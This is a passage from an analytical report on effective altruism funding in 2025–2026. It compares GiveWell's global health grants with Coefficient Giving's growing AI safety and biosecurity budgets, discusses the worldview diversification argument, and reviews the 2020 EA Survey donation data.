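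Coefficient also advises donors other than Good Ventures, so it is unclear whose money funds a grant. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog, a member of Coefficient's AI governance and policy team, agreed that people should stop saying the organisation "is funding" a project when it has only recommended the grant. If an outside donor pays for a grant on Coefficient's advice, both may count it in their totals.

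### Money raised and money granted

GiveWell's income in a given year can differ from the grants it approves that year. It began 2025 with $413 million available, which covered nearly all the grants it approved that year, so most of the record amount it raised in 2025 will pay for later work. Moore's $490 million is closer to what donors gave than to what charities were promised. GiveWell directed $427 million to programmes, of which $128 million came from Coefficient and about $299 million from everyone else. Replacing Moore's figure with $299 million lowers the network's global health share from 52% to 47% and raises the GCR share from 30% to 33%.

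Donations are better evidence of what donors wanted in 2025, while grants are better evidence of which programmes received funding. Until 2020 GiveWell reported a single "money moved" figure that mixed the two, but it stopped because it found the figure hard to produce consistently.

GiveWell's year runs from February to January, to keep the December and January rush of donations together. The largest grant it counts in 2025, $62.6 million for mosquito nets in four Nigerian states, dates from January 2026. Counting that grant in 2026 would reduce the 2025 total by about 15%. GiveWell also counts the full value of a multi-year grant when it makes the commitment, though charities may receive less if they don't meet the conditions.

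These choices will matter more for 2026. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports over $400 million in grants by the middle of the year, almost as much as in all of 2025, and a new promise of $1 billion from Coefficient. Coefficient will suddenly look like a global health funder if a compiler counts the full amount in the year it was promised, but the change will look much smaller if the compiler counts only payments as they are made.

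### Grants that appear late or never

Counts that rely on public databases miss recent grants. According to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, Coefficient Giving usually publishes a grant within a few months, but sometimes waits for the recipient to announce it. In rare cases it never publishes a grant, because doing so could endanger the recipient or undermine work in a sensitive political or legal environment. Some AI policy grants might well fit that description, but Coefficient doesn't break down its unpublished grants by cause.

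Incomplete data misled Rubens in the first version of his compilation, from November 2025. He concluded that EA funding had fallen steadily since 2022 and that money for AI was displacing money for global health. He had estimated GiveWell's 2025 total by doubling the grants published for the first half of the year, but a commenter pointed out that GiveWell expected to grant $155 million more. Another commenter found signs that Coefficient's database lacked as much as half of its 2025 spending on GCR. Rubens added the missing data and withdrew the claim that total funding was falling.

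A newer website, *EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026), makes the same kind of data easier to search. It automatically gathers the grants that major EA funders publish. Soon after its launch, a user noticed that it listed no Coefficient grants after September, although Coefficient's own pages did. Foerster fixed the problem within hours, but the site still can't include grants that funders haven't published.

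### Which funders count?

Every total depends on which funders are counted, and there is no agreed rule for choosing them. A reader asked Moore and Hoeijmakers why their memo left out the Gates Foundation, which also tries to give effectively but has no formal tie to EA. They replied that they didn't know how much of its grantmaking would meet their standard, and hoped to include the part that did. The foundation spends several times as much each year as the whole EA network. Counting just $1 billion of its global health grants in 2025 would have raised global health's share to about 68% and lowered GCR's to about 20%, with no change in effective altruists' priorities.

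One commenter on Rubens's post suspected that most of the money reaching "EA charities" comes from funders missing from these counts, and suggested starting from the charities and asking who funds each one. The compiler of the 2022 figures had considered this, but found the data much harder to get than expected and met little enthusiasm for the project.

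## What do GiveWell's recommendations show?

GiveWell's list of recommended charities is very weak evidence of how its staff or donors see AI risk, because GiveWell considers only global health and development. Donations are better evidence, because the donors could have given to AI safety funds instead. In 2025, donors other than Coefficient Giving gave about $500 million through GiveWell. But nearly three-quarters of that came from 39 donors, and nobody has published how many of GiveWell's donors are effective altruists or ever considered giving to AI work.

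### How GiveWell chooses programmes

GiveWell compares programmes as different as vaccines and clean water by converting their benefits into a common unit. One unit is the value of doubling consumption for a year for someone living on $2.15 a day. Preventing a death is worth many units, and the exact number depends on a moral judgment about how extra income compares with a longer life.

GiveWell estimates that giving cash to people that poor produces about 0.003 units per dollar, or one unit for roughly $330. It uses this as its benchmark, so a programme rated "6x" does six times as much good per dollar. Since May 2026, 6x has been the minimum rating for a grant. A $1 million grant therefore has to do at least as much good as doubling the consumption of 18,000 very poor people for a year.

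The minimum depends on how much money GiveWell expects to have. In 2025 it was 8x, although the average dollar granted achieved about 16x. Lowering it to 6x may allow about $90 million of grants in 2026 that GiveWell would otherwise have turned down. Top charities must also have a high likelihood of strong impact, a track record, and room for more funding, meaning that they can put more money to good use before each extra dollar does much less good.

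GiveWell calls its estimates "extremely rough" and warns against taking them literally. It raised its cost-effectiveness estimate for the charity GiveDirectly's main cash programme to three or four times the earlier figure after new research on the programme. Devex's *Can this movement get more donors to maximize their impact* describes how GiveWell also dropped No Lean Season, which lent money to seasonal migrants, from its top charities after a randomised trial found no effect on migration.

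### What a life costs

GiveWell has four top charities. The costs below come from its *Our Top Charities*, and the costs per life saved are averages for money GiveWell directed in 2022–24. The last column is the cost per life saved divided by the cost of delivery.

| Programme and charity | Cost of delivery | Cost per life saved | Amount delivered per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal malaria medicine (Malaria Consortium) | $7 per child | $4,000 | about 570 children |
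| Mosquito nets (Against Malaria Foundation) | $6 per net | $5,500 | about 920 nets |
| Vitamin A supplements (Helen Keller Intl) | $2 per child per year | $3,500 | about 1,750 child-years |
| Cash for parents who bring babies for vaccination (New Incentives) | $146 per infant | $4,500 | about 31 infants |

Most children who sleep under malaria nets would have survived without them, and it takes about 920 nets to prevent one death. A $1,000 donation pays for about 170 nets, so it prevents 0.18 deaths in expectation.

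GiveWell's figures for 2025 are consistent with these costs. It directed $427 million that year and expects the grants to save about 86,000 lives, or roughly $5,000 per life. The average cost for life-saving programmes alone must be lower, because some of the money paid for research and for programmes that mainly raise incomes.

### Where the 2025 money went

GiveWell approved $418 million in grants in its 2025 year. It directed $427 million in total, which also includes donations that people earmarked for a particular top charity.

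GiveWell (2026) reported that $309 million of the grants went to programmes other than the top charities ($303 million in its later metrics report). This was the first time that most of the money had gone to other programmes. Funding for the top charities fell by 59% in a year, to $125 million. GiveWell attributes the fall to how much those charities needed in 2025, not to a lower opinion of them.

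Bed nets remained a major part of GiveWell's funding, even outside the top charities. The largest item there was $63 million for the Malaria Consortium to distribute nets, which counts as "other" because the Malaria Consortium is a top charity only for its malaria medicine. Together with the Against Malaria Foundation's $55 million, nets received about 28% of everything GiveWell directed. Malaria work of all kinds received 39%, vaccination 12%, malnutrition treatment 9% and water 8%. The listed grant closest to AI is $225,000 for interviewing community health workers by chatbot.

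The $616 million raised is also consistent with Moore's estimate of roughly $490 million, which counts only money that passed through GiveWell's own bank accounts. Coefficient Giving committed $100 million of the total, and individuals sent another $20 million directly to charities, which leaves $496 million. The $6 million difference is probably due to rounding or a preliminary figure, since Moore was writing about three months before GiveWell finished its accounts.

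Even the $616 million figure leaves out some donations made on GiveWell's advice. In 2017 GiveWell guessed that only about half of the donors and dollars it influenced came through GiveWell, with the rest going directly to the charities. It made less effort to track direct donations in 2025 because they are hard to verify.

### Who supplies the money

The table shows who gave the $496 million that went through GiveWell, almost none of which came from Coefficient.

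| Size of donor, 2025 | Number of donors | Amount, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million or more | 39 | 359.7 | 73% |
| $100,000 to $999,999 | 176 | 39.8 | 8% |
| $10,000 to $99,999 | 1,927 | 45.1 | 9% |
| $1,000 to $9,999 | 9,703 | 26.5 | 5% |
| Under $1,000 | 23,253 | 6.0 | 1% |
| Anonymous | unknown | 18.9 | 4% |

Two-thirds of the identified donors gave less than $1,000, and together they supplied about 1% of the money. Coefficient and the 39 largest donors together gave three-quarters of what GiveWell raised.

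The largest donors, those giving at least $1 million, also accounted for $208 million of the $240 million increase in donations through GiveWell between 2024 and 2025. There were 26 such donors in 2024.

The number of donors, by contrast, fell from about 41,900 in 2021 to 30,800 in 2024, then rose to 35,100 in 2025. The movement was paying more attention to AI during the decline, but GiveWell's figures don't show whether the donors who left switched to AI causes, gave directly to a charity or stopped giving.

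### Are the donors effective altruists?

*Our work on outreach*, published in 2014, is GiveWell's most detailed account of how donors find it. It covers the 95 largest donors of the previous three years, excluding institutions. GiveWell knew how 84 of them had found it. Twenty-two had been looking for advice on where to give, and they gave $4.9 million of the group's $11.4 million. Another 21 came through Peter Singer, 11 through friends or colleagues, eight through the *New York Times*, and six through Marginal Revolution, an economics blog. The categories overlap, since some people who were already looking for advice found GiveWell in Singer's book *The Life You Can Save*.

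The categories for how GiveWell's big donors had found it included neither effective altruism nor LessWrong, although GiveWell credited one supporter, Jonah Sinick, with introducing it to the LessWrong community. The 813 effective altruists in .impact and Charity Science's *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* had most often first heard of the movement from LessWrong, friends or Giving What We Can. Some big donors were also members of the movement, but the two groups had tended to find GiveWell and the movement in different ways.

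GiveWell has since advertised more widely. In the last quarter of 2021 it spent $1.2 million on podcast advertising and traced $1.8 million in donations to those ads. Arjmand and Hassenfeld also describe focus groups in which existing donors valued rigorous research and responded less to emotional appeals. Effective altruists would describe themselves this way, but so would many careful people who have never heard of the movement.

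Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities much as GiveWell recommends health programmes, asked its donors in a survey whether they identified as effective altruists, and 72% of respondents did. It warns that the result doesn't generalise to all its donors, and there is even less reason to apply it to GiveWell's. Devex wrote that "many" of the donors who use such recommendations are effective altruists, which is surely true but could describe a wide range of proportions.

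### What GiveWell's founders have said about AI

GiveWell's founders, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, were considering AI risk long before it became a political issue. In 2010 Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that he didn't see Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, as a strong opportunity for donors. It was then the best-known group working on AI risk. Karnofsky said he would attend its annual conference and might change his mind. One commenter replied that the problem didn't suit GiveWell's standard method.

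He interviewed the institute's staff the following year. When he asked them to describe everything it was doing, they first named a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as diet and nutrition, according to the notes in Karnofsky (2011).

In a long LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) argued that the institute's claims about the importance of its work were wrong and poorly argued, and questioned whether its staff were suited to the task. He also rejected the idea that even a small chance of the institute being right was enough reason to support it. Karnofsky noted that Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, had read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered in clear writing.

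GiveWell once considered an AI charity and declined to recommend it. That is some evidence of what Karnofsky thought of the institute in 2012, but it isn't evidence that he thought AI was safe. One of his objections was that the institute's work might make an AI catastrophe more likely, which implies that he thought a catastrophe was possible.

Meanwhile, GiveWell helped create the organisation that now supplies most of the movement's money for catastrophic risks. Cari Tuna read about GiveWell in Singer's book, met Karnofsky and joined GiveWell's board in 2011. Good Ventures gave $750,000 to GiveWell's top two charities that December and more than $9 million to its top charities in 2013. GiveWell's partnership with Good Ventures became Open Philanthropy, which separated from GiveWell in June 2017 and is now called Coefficient Giving. Tuna is still on GiveWell's board, and Hassenfeld, now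 GiveWell's chief executive, is on Coefficient's, according to GiveWell (2017, since updated).

Karnofsky's views on AI had changed a great deal by the time of his interview in Klein (2021). He argued that this century is the most important in human history, partly because AI could greatly speed up technological progress.

The split is also part of the reason GiveWell now has so many donors besides Coefficient, its largest funder. Before late 2017, GiveWell had put little effort into finding donors. It then decided to build a fundraising team, partly because Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, had chosen to give most of its money outside global health. GiveWell aimed to raise $100 million a year from other donors by the end of 2022, and it passed that amount in 2020.

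### What follows about AI

GiveWell recommends malaria charities, but it never ranked malaria against AI safety, so its recommendations don't show that careful effective altruists doubt the case for AI safety. Its researchers could all expect an AI catastrophe and still recommend the same charities, provided they kept working on global health. Karnofsky helped to build both GiveWell and a funder of AI safety.

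GiveWell's estimates can be used as a standard for AI work. At $5,500 per life saved, $100 million spent on mosquito nets saves about 18,000 people. If only people now alive are counted, an AI project with the same budget would match that by lowering the chance of human extinction by about one in 440,000. GiveWell cannot tell donors whether any project would achieve this.

The donations are more informative than the list, because donors could have given to catastrophic risks instead. Moore's memo names two funds that Giving What We Can relies on for advice about those risks, Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Yet in 2025 donors gave about five times as much through GiveWell as they did to all catastrophic risks through all the organisations other than Coefficient. That ratio would be very hard to explain if fear of AI dominated the giving of everyone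 who takes advice from this network.

The ratio is weaker evidence about effective altruists in particular. Someone who found GiveWell through a podcast advertisement may never have heard of the Long-Term Future Fund, let alone rejected it. GiveWell also doesn't publish what its donors give elsewhere, so a person who gave $10,000 for nets and $50,000 for AI safety would appear in its figures only as a supporter of global health. For the same reason, the figures can't show whether people who worry more about AI give a larger share of their donations to AI safety.

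A donor can give to GiveWell and still take AI into account. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving gave rapid progress in AI as a secondary reason for spending faster on global health.

How much the donations show about effective altruism depends mostly on how many of the 39 largest donors are effective altruists. These donors gave an average of $9.2 million each, so if six who gave about that much are effective altruists, they supply the roughly $50 million that keeps funding for global health ahead of funding for catastrophic risks. GiveWell presumably knows most of the 39 personally and could easily ask them.

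## How does the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, decide its split?

Coefficient Giving divides its money between AI and health mainly by judgment. Its staff estimate cost-effectiveness to compare one health grant with another, but they have published no formula for dividing money between health and AI. The donors are close to that decision. Coefficient's main funder, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own, and Cari Tuna, one of the couple behind Good Ventures, also chairs Coefficient, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 Stanford PACS interview with her. Moving a tenth of Coefficient's 2025 budget from AI to malaria would have shifted the split for the whole EA network by about five percentage points.

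Moore estimates that in 2025 half of Coefficient's money went to global catastrophic risks (GCR), 35% to global health and 10% to animals. The last two shares come to about $450 million, which roughly agrees with Coefficient's own figures. Its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports over $400 million in grants for people and farm animals. That work includes campaigns for new housing in California and Washington State, so global health alone may have received somewhat less than Moore estimates.

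Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, an update from about September 2026, covers the other side of the budget. In 2025 Coefficient committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for a field) and $65 million to biosecurity, together about 40% of a $1 billion budget. If the $400 million for people and animals was another 40%, the GCR share was between 40% and 60%, and Moore's estimate is in the middle of that range.

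The $351 million also gives a better estimate of AI's share of all EA money, about 18% of the roughly $2 billion that the network moved in 2025. Coefficient's description of the figure doesn't mention AI policy, and smaller funders support AI safety too, so the full share was probably about a fifth. Members' survey answers implied that they wanted between a fifth and a quarter.

### Why pay for causes that look second best?

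Coefficient Giving divides its money among several causes instead of giving everything to whichever one it thinks best. Karnofsky, who then led the funder under an earlier name, explained why in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). By a "worldview" he means a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. One worldview favours well-tested charities for the global poor, another favours farm animals, and a third favours reducing catastrophic risks. They differ about facts, morality and how to reason under uncertainty, and it is often hard to tell these disagreements apart. Worldview diversification means putting significant resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible.

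Karnofsky began with the case against splitting the money. In 2016 GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100. Karnofsky's organisation estimated that campaigns aimed at food companies spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gets two years of life that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, at a cent each. Somebody who values a hen's year as much as a human's should think the campaigns 10,000 times as good as bed nets. Somebody who values the human year 100 times as much should still think them 100 times as good, and somebody who thinks hens don't matter should think them worthless. The two causes are about equally good only if the true value of a hen falls in a narrow range, which would be a remarkable coincidence. So one worldview is probably far better than the others, and a funder who wants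 to do the most good in expectation should apparently put all its money behind the worldview it thinks is best.

The reply depends on the claims that the funder is so uncertain that further thought could make any of the worldviews look best, and that each cause has diminishing returns. Karnofsky guessed that spending ten times as much on a cause such as farm animal welfare or AI risk would achieve only about twice as much.

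Suppose a funder has ten equal portions of money and ten worldviews. One portion does 5 units of good in the best worldview and 1 unit in each of the other nine, so giving each worldview one portion produces 5 + 9 = 14 units. Ten portions in the best worldview do only twice as much good as one, or 2 × 5 = 10 units. The funder therefore does more good by spreading the money, even though it knows which worldview is best.

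The result changes if the best worldview is much better than the rest. If one portion does *r* units of good under that worldview, concentrating produces 2*r* and spreading produces *r* + 9, so concentrating does more good once *r* is above nine. Karnofsky accepts that diminishing returns probably can't justify diversifying when one worldview is orders of magnitude better. The hen calculation gave ratios of 100 and 10,000, so his argument works only if such ratios shouldn't be taken at face value. He thinks they shouldn't, and treats the plausible worldviews as being "in the same ballpark of expected value".

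He also allows for mistakes in the estimates. Suppose one of the ten worldviews is really worth 1,000 units per portion, but nobody knows which. Spreading the money across all ten is certain to capture those 1,000 units. Unless the funder can guess better than chance, betting everything on one has a one in ten chance of capturing 2,000 units, for an expected value of 200.

Another of his arguments doesn't require any common measure of good. Before knowing which of them will be rich, people with incompatible values might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will put some into each person's favourite cause. The rich person would then achieve about half as much for their own cause, since ten times the money would only have doubled the result. Everyone else would gain far more than that. Karnofsky thinks a large funder should act as if it had made this agreement.

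Working in several fields also has practical benefits, because a funder that already has staff in them can expand quickly if it changes its mind and can advise donors who disagree with it. But Karnofsky says splitting money across causes makes no sense for someone giving "$100 or even $100,000 per year", or for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest. An ordinary donor who shared all of Tuna's beliefs might therefore reasonably give everything to either AI safety or malaria.

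### Does the argument hold up?

Some longtermists deny that the worldviews are roughly comparable. They argue that the future could contain so much value that working on it is best even if there is a 99% chance that the arguments for doing so are wrong. Karnofsky replies that they have left themselves no realistic way to change their minds, and that he is also uncertain about the method of multiplying values by probabilities. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but he admits that he finds this kind of uncertainty hard to model formally. The argument therefore supports giving something to each worldview but doesn't determine how much, and a split of 90% to AI and 10% to everything else could satisfy it as well as an even one.

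The philosopher Richard Chappell makes a different objection in *EA worldviews need rethinking*. He doubts that some of the worldviews are coherent enough to deserve a share. Chappell thinks that someone who says larger benefits elsewhere can't outweigh the duty to save a child's life would also have to say that benefits to other children can't outweigh it, and he doubts that a coherent view can rest on that. A commenter answered that coherence may not matter much, because separate categories give donors with different feelings something to support. Chappell accepted that as a way to serve donors but not as a guide to what a funder should believe. His objection implies that a worldview shouldn't get money merely because many people hold it. A funder could still support bed nets for coherent reasons, such as distrust of speculative estimates.

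Karnofsky's guess about diminishing returns also looks dated. In 2016 he thought that "tens of millions of dollars per year" could fund the best opportunities in a field such as AI risk for about a decade, and that returns would diminish strongly beyond that. Coefficient now expects to commit over $1 billion to AI in 2026. Both can be right if the field has grown enough to use the extra money well, and the growth in the number of AI safety organisations suggests that it has, at least partly. But if returns in AI safety diminish less than he expected, this argument for also funding work against malaria is weaker.

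Coefficient's current leaders disagree about how much worldview diversification should count. According to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), Alexander Berger, the chief executive, sees some extra value in GiveWell's safer, better-tested grants because they add to that diversification. Otis Reid, who leads the work on global health and wellbeing, thinks the ordinary comparison of returns already captures that benefit.

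### How the budgets are set

In 2016 Karnofsky's method was informal. Staff funded each cause until returns seemed to fall steeply or the money could clearly do more elsewhere. They compared grants with cash transfers to poor people where possible, and otherwise asked whether a grant would substantially strengthen the people and organisations working on the problem. They also accepted weaker proposals in especially promising or neglected causes. This approach was workable partly because the organisation had enough money to fund everything that met these standards.

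A later version of the idea divided the money in two stages. *OpenPhil's update on cause prioritization*, a LessWrong post summarising it, describes first giving each worldview a "bucket" of capital, then dividing each bucket among causes. A longtermist bucket might pay for work on pandemics and for efforts to improve decision-making. Estimates of cost-effectiveness can guide the second stage, but in the first, somebody has to choose the size of each bucket.

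Within global health and wellbeing, Coefficient Giving sets a "bar", the minimum cost-effectiveness a grant must reach. In July 2026 it lowered the bar from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. At 1,000x, each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, or must help save years of healthy life at $100 each. The old bar allowed only about $50, so the change roughly doubled the most Coefficient Giving will pay for a year of healthy life.

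GiveWell measures cost-effectiveness in different units, so Coefficient has to convert them. Researchers from both organisations assessed samples of each other's grants in 2022 and 2025. In 2025 they nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient's estimates for its own grants were about three times GiveWell's. Much of this gap concerned riskier work, such as policy campaigns, where the researchers had to guess the chance of success. Coefficient gave equal weight to both sides and raised the adjustment it calls a "fudge factor" from 1.18 to 1.6. It also found that health benefits made up 77% of the value of GiveWell's grants, rather than the 50% it had assumed, and it values health relative to income 25% more than GiveWell does. Together, the two changes made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% more cost-effective.

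Under the new conversion, 9x in GiveWell's units equals about 2,000x in Coefficient's, and 4.5x equals about 1,000x. GiveWell's current minimum of 6x is therefore about 1,300x. GiveWell is turning down some programmes that would meet Coefficient's lower minimum, so Coefficient can do more good by giving GiveWell more money until the two minimums are equal.

Coefficient has published no similar conversion between malaria nets and AI safety. Berger wrote in his 2025 letter that Coefficient tries to equalise returns "within and sometimes across cause areas", and that it still faces some "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". Two teams using similar methods disagreed by a factor of three about policy and research grants in health. Comparing those grants with research on AI systems that don't yet exist would depend much more on judgment, and therefore on what Coefficient's leaders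 believe about AI.

### What the leaders believe about AI

Karnofsky is the clearest case of a leader whose beliefs changed before the budget did. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he lists AI risk among the subjects on which his views had changed "fairly dramatically". But in 2016 he still thought the AI grants would more likely than not achieve nothing, and he supported them because a success could matter enormously. Good Ventures later described his writing about humanity's future as part of the worldview behind the longtermist team's grants. He left in April 2024, before the largest increases in AI spending.

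Berger spent most of his career at Coefficient on global health and wellbeing, and he initially doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. By March 2026 he was struck by how much more accurate than him the people who expected powerful AI soon had been, though he also noted that extrapolating from recent progress is the kind of reasoning that can drive bubbles. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), a Semafor interview, quotes Berger explaining the original interest in AI as a response to "a low probability, but a really big outcome", which is an argument from expected value.

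Tuna's account is similar. She told Stanford PACS that for most of her time in philanthropy her heart was in global health, and that she didn't fully feel her colleagues' urgency about AI. She came to share it as AI kept improving, and because she trusted the people closest to the work. She says her concern about global health hasn't diminished by comparison. Moskovitz's position is less visible, but Coefficient reports an expectation that Good Ventures shares: if the world handles transformative AI safely, it could become massively richer. ("Transformative" AI is AI powerful enough to change society profoundly.)

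Coefficient's leaders thus became more concerned about AI, and its AI budget grew. The organisation names their growing concern as a cause of the increase. In the September update, the head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking gives shorter expected timelines as the first reason for spending more and faster. Coefficient has also created a team to plan for the possibility that transformative AI will arrive within a few years. This is stronger evidence that beliefs affect spending than the fact that concern and the budget rose together. But the most visible change was in beliefs about how soon powerful AI will arrive, and none of these leaders says that the chance of catastrophe has gone up.

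Berger also attributes the growth in technical AI safety grants, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, partly to better models, which had made safety experiments more practical. The field had previously lacked useful lines of research, but by early 2025 it mainly lacked money and people. These changes would have given a funder good reason to spend more even if its fears hadn't changed. In its September update, Coefficient also says it hopes for new donors and wants to have larger organisations ready for them to fund.

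### The AI grants

The grants have become very large for a field that was tiny a decade ago. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, received $36 million in November 2025, according to Smith. By September 2026, Coefficient's staff had recommended giving it more than $70 million over the next two years. Kairos, which was founded only in mid-2024 and supports university groups and other routes into AI safety work, announced $50 million in funding for two years.

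Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that researches alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI, got $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient had given it over the previous four. Coefficient also gave the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman an initial $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, approving the grant 12 days after the first conversation.

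In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million to its AI portfolio, about as much as in all of 2025. Berger had warned in March that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because creating new organisations takes so much staff time. But by September, AI giving for the year was on course to be roughly triple the 2025 total.

Staff time is still the main limit on AI grantmaking. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an advertisement for jobs on Coefficient's AI teams, the organisation expects a new grantmaker to direct over $30 million in the first year, and possibly over $100 million. If that is right, the leaders would like to spend more on AI than this year's budget shows. Health spending is easier to increase because GiveWell does the research and its charities can often expand their existing programmes. Coefficient gives this as one reason for choosing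 GiveWell when it wants to spend quickly. The split therefore depends partly on which grants Coefficient can make fastest.

### $4.5 billion for GiveWell's recommendations

In December 2025 Coefficient committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, which it expected to be a little over 10% of its giving that year. Good Ventures' available assets had risen by about half since the end of 2023, and GiveWell's recommendations looked better under the new conversion. GiveWell had also raised less than expected from sources other than Coefficient. Its median projection for 2024 was $421 million, but it raised $307 million. Coefficient added a little extra to correct for a suspected bias towards its own projects.

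On 23 July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised the $175 million to $1 billion, mainly because it expected much more money for global health in later years from Good Ventures and other donors, including people with new wealth from AI companies. If that money arrives, the best programmes that are unfunded today will save lives more cheaply than those still unfunded later. Charities also need time to hire staff and enter new regions before they can use much larger sums. It called the increase a "one-off surge" and gave Good Ventures' long-standing wish to spend faster as a third reason.

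The second factor was AI. If transformative AI makes the world far richer, poor countries will need less charity later, so money for global health does more good now. Berger and Reid have different timelines, but Coefficient says that shorter timelines and greater confidence in transformative AI both favour spending "a fixed pot" of health money sooner. This is a reason to spend more on global health now because of AI, but it doesn't imply that health deserves a larger share in the long run. The argument also assumes that AI will go well, since a donor convinced that AI will soon kill everyone would have a different reason to spend quickly.

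AI has also changed what the health budget funds. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertised a Coefficient programme worth $10–30 million to study how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. Anyone who classifies grants by the department that makes them would count all of this money as global health.

Coefficient Giving soon extended the surge. On 30 November, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028. With the $1 billion for 2026, the total is $4.5 billion in three years, compared with a little over $1 billion in the previous decade. Some of the malaria money will go through a new partnership with the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes, but only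 to work that meets GiveWell's standard.

Reid says the reasoning is largely the same as in July, but he now gives Moskovitz and Tuna's wish to spend faster as the main reason. He also cites the expected new money and the time charities need to grow, but doesn't repeat the argument about AI. The explanations are compatible, but the change in emphasis suggests that the size of the commitment depends heavily on what the two donors want and can afford.

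The new money may not come. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) explains that the forecast multiplies three very uncertain quantities: the value of some volatile assets, the share of them that their owners will soon give away, and the part of that share that will go to global health and wellbeing. It says the total is about as likely to be far larger than expected as it is to be small or zero.

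### Both sides of the ledger

The table combines Coefficient's figures for AI, biosecurity and GiveWell. It leaves out Coefficient's other health grants and its animal grants, because Coefficient has published no comparable 2026 total for them.

| $ million | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | 351 | on track for over 1,000 |
| Biosecurity | 65 | over 150 by about September |
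| GiveWell's recommendations, committed | 100 | 1,000 |
| GiveWell's recommendations, grants funded | 128 | 373 by 30 November |

In 2025 Coefficient committed about three and a half times as much to AI as to GiveWell's recommendations. For 2026 the two commitments are roughly equal. But by the end of November only $373 million of the GiveWell money had been awarded as grants, so a count of grants will probably show AI far ahead. That figure even includes the $63 million grant for nets in Nigeria that GiveWell assigns to 2025.

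Smith reported in September that Coefficient was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, but its commitments to AI, biosecurity and GiveWell already total more than that, so these figures aren't parts of one budget. The most likely explanation is that the $2 billion leaves out some of the GiveWell money that will become grants later. AI would get at least half of a $2 billion total, a larger share than in 2025, even though 2026 is also the year of Coefficient's biggest promise to global health.

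GiveWell's recommendations could receive more than AI in 2027. If the malaria money is spread evenly over two years, they will be due to receive $2.5 billion that year. Coefficient has announced no AI budget for 2027, and its AI grants would have to more than double again to match that amount.

Some of the AI money may eventually pay for malaria nets. Coefficient sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. The Against Malaria Foundation announced in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that it will receive any shares from these investments. Coefficient gives the shares away so that neither it nor Good Ventures has a financial interest in the companies while Coefficient works on AI policy. The shares won't produce cash for some time, and nobody knows what they will be worth.

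## Where do individual donors and rationalist funders give?

Individual effective altruists who say where they donate give mostly to global health, while the funders closest to the rationalists give nearly everything to AI. The evidence about individuals is old, because the 2020 EA Survey was the last to ask which charities people supported. It covered donations made in 2019, before ChatGPT and most of the growth in AI safety funding.

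### The last survey to ask

Rethink Priorities' *Donation* analyses the answers of 2,056 people. About 1,400 of them reported their 2019 donations, which totalled $10.7 million. Only 429 people, or 20.9% of the sample, said anything about where the money went. The last column below gives each category's share of the $3.1 million that went to all four.

| 2019 donations | People who gave (of 429) | Amount | Share |
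|---|---|---|---|
| Global health and development | 266 (62%) | $1.70 million | 55% |
| Animal welfare | 117 (27%) | $0.65 million | 21% |
| Long-term future and AI | 78 (18%) | $0.42 million | 14% |
| Building the EA movement | 74 (17%) | $0.33 million | 11% |

Global health got about four times as much as AI and the long-term future. The AI figure is probably too low, because the published code counts only two recipients in that category: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which made grants to reduce catastrophic risks. It counts six recipients for global health and five for animals. Donors to a university's AI safety group had to write it in, and all write-ins went into a fifth category, "other".

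Misclassification can't explain the whole gap. The "Other" category totaled about $375,000, including some global health money that the code counts twice. If all of it had gone to AI, the long-term category would have received at most 23% of the money with a known destination, compared with 49% for global health. Adding every donation for building the movement, on the theory that a bigger movement produces more AI safety researchers, raises the long-term share to 32%.

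A bigger problem is that respondents didn't say where over two-thirds of the $10.7 million went. The published averages and standard deviations imply that one person in the UK gave at least $1.5 million. No respondent can have reported giving that much to all five categories combined, so the biggest donor must have left at least part of the question blank. If most of that person's donations went to AI, AI would have come close to global health or overtaken it. The survey is therefore decent evidence of what typical donors supported in 2019, but it can't reliably show how the total was divided among causes.

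### Giving compared with the ratings

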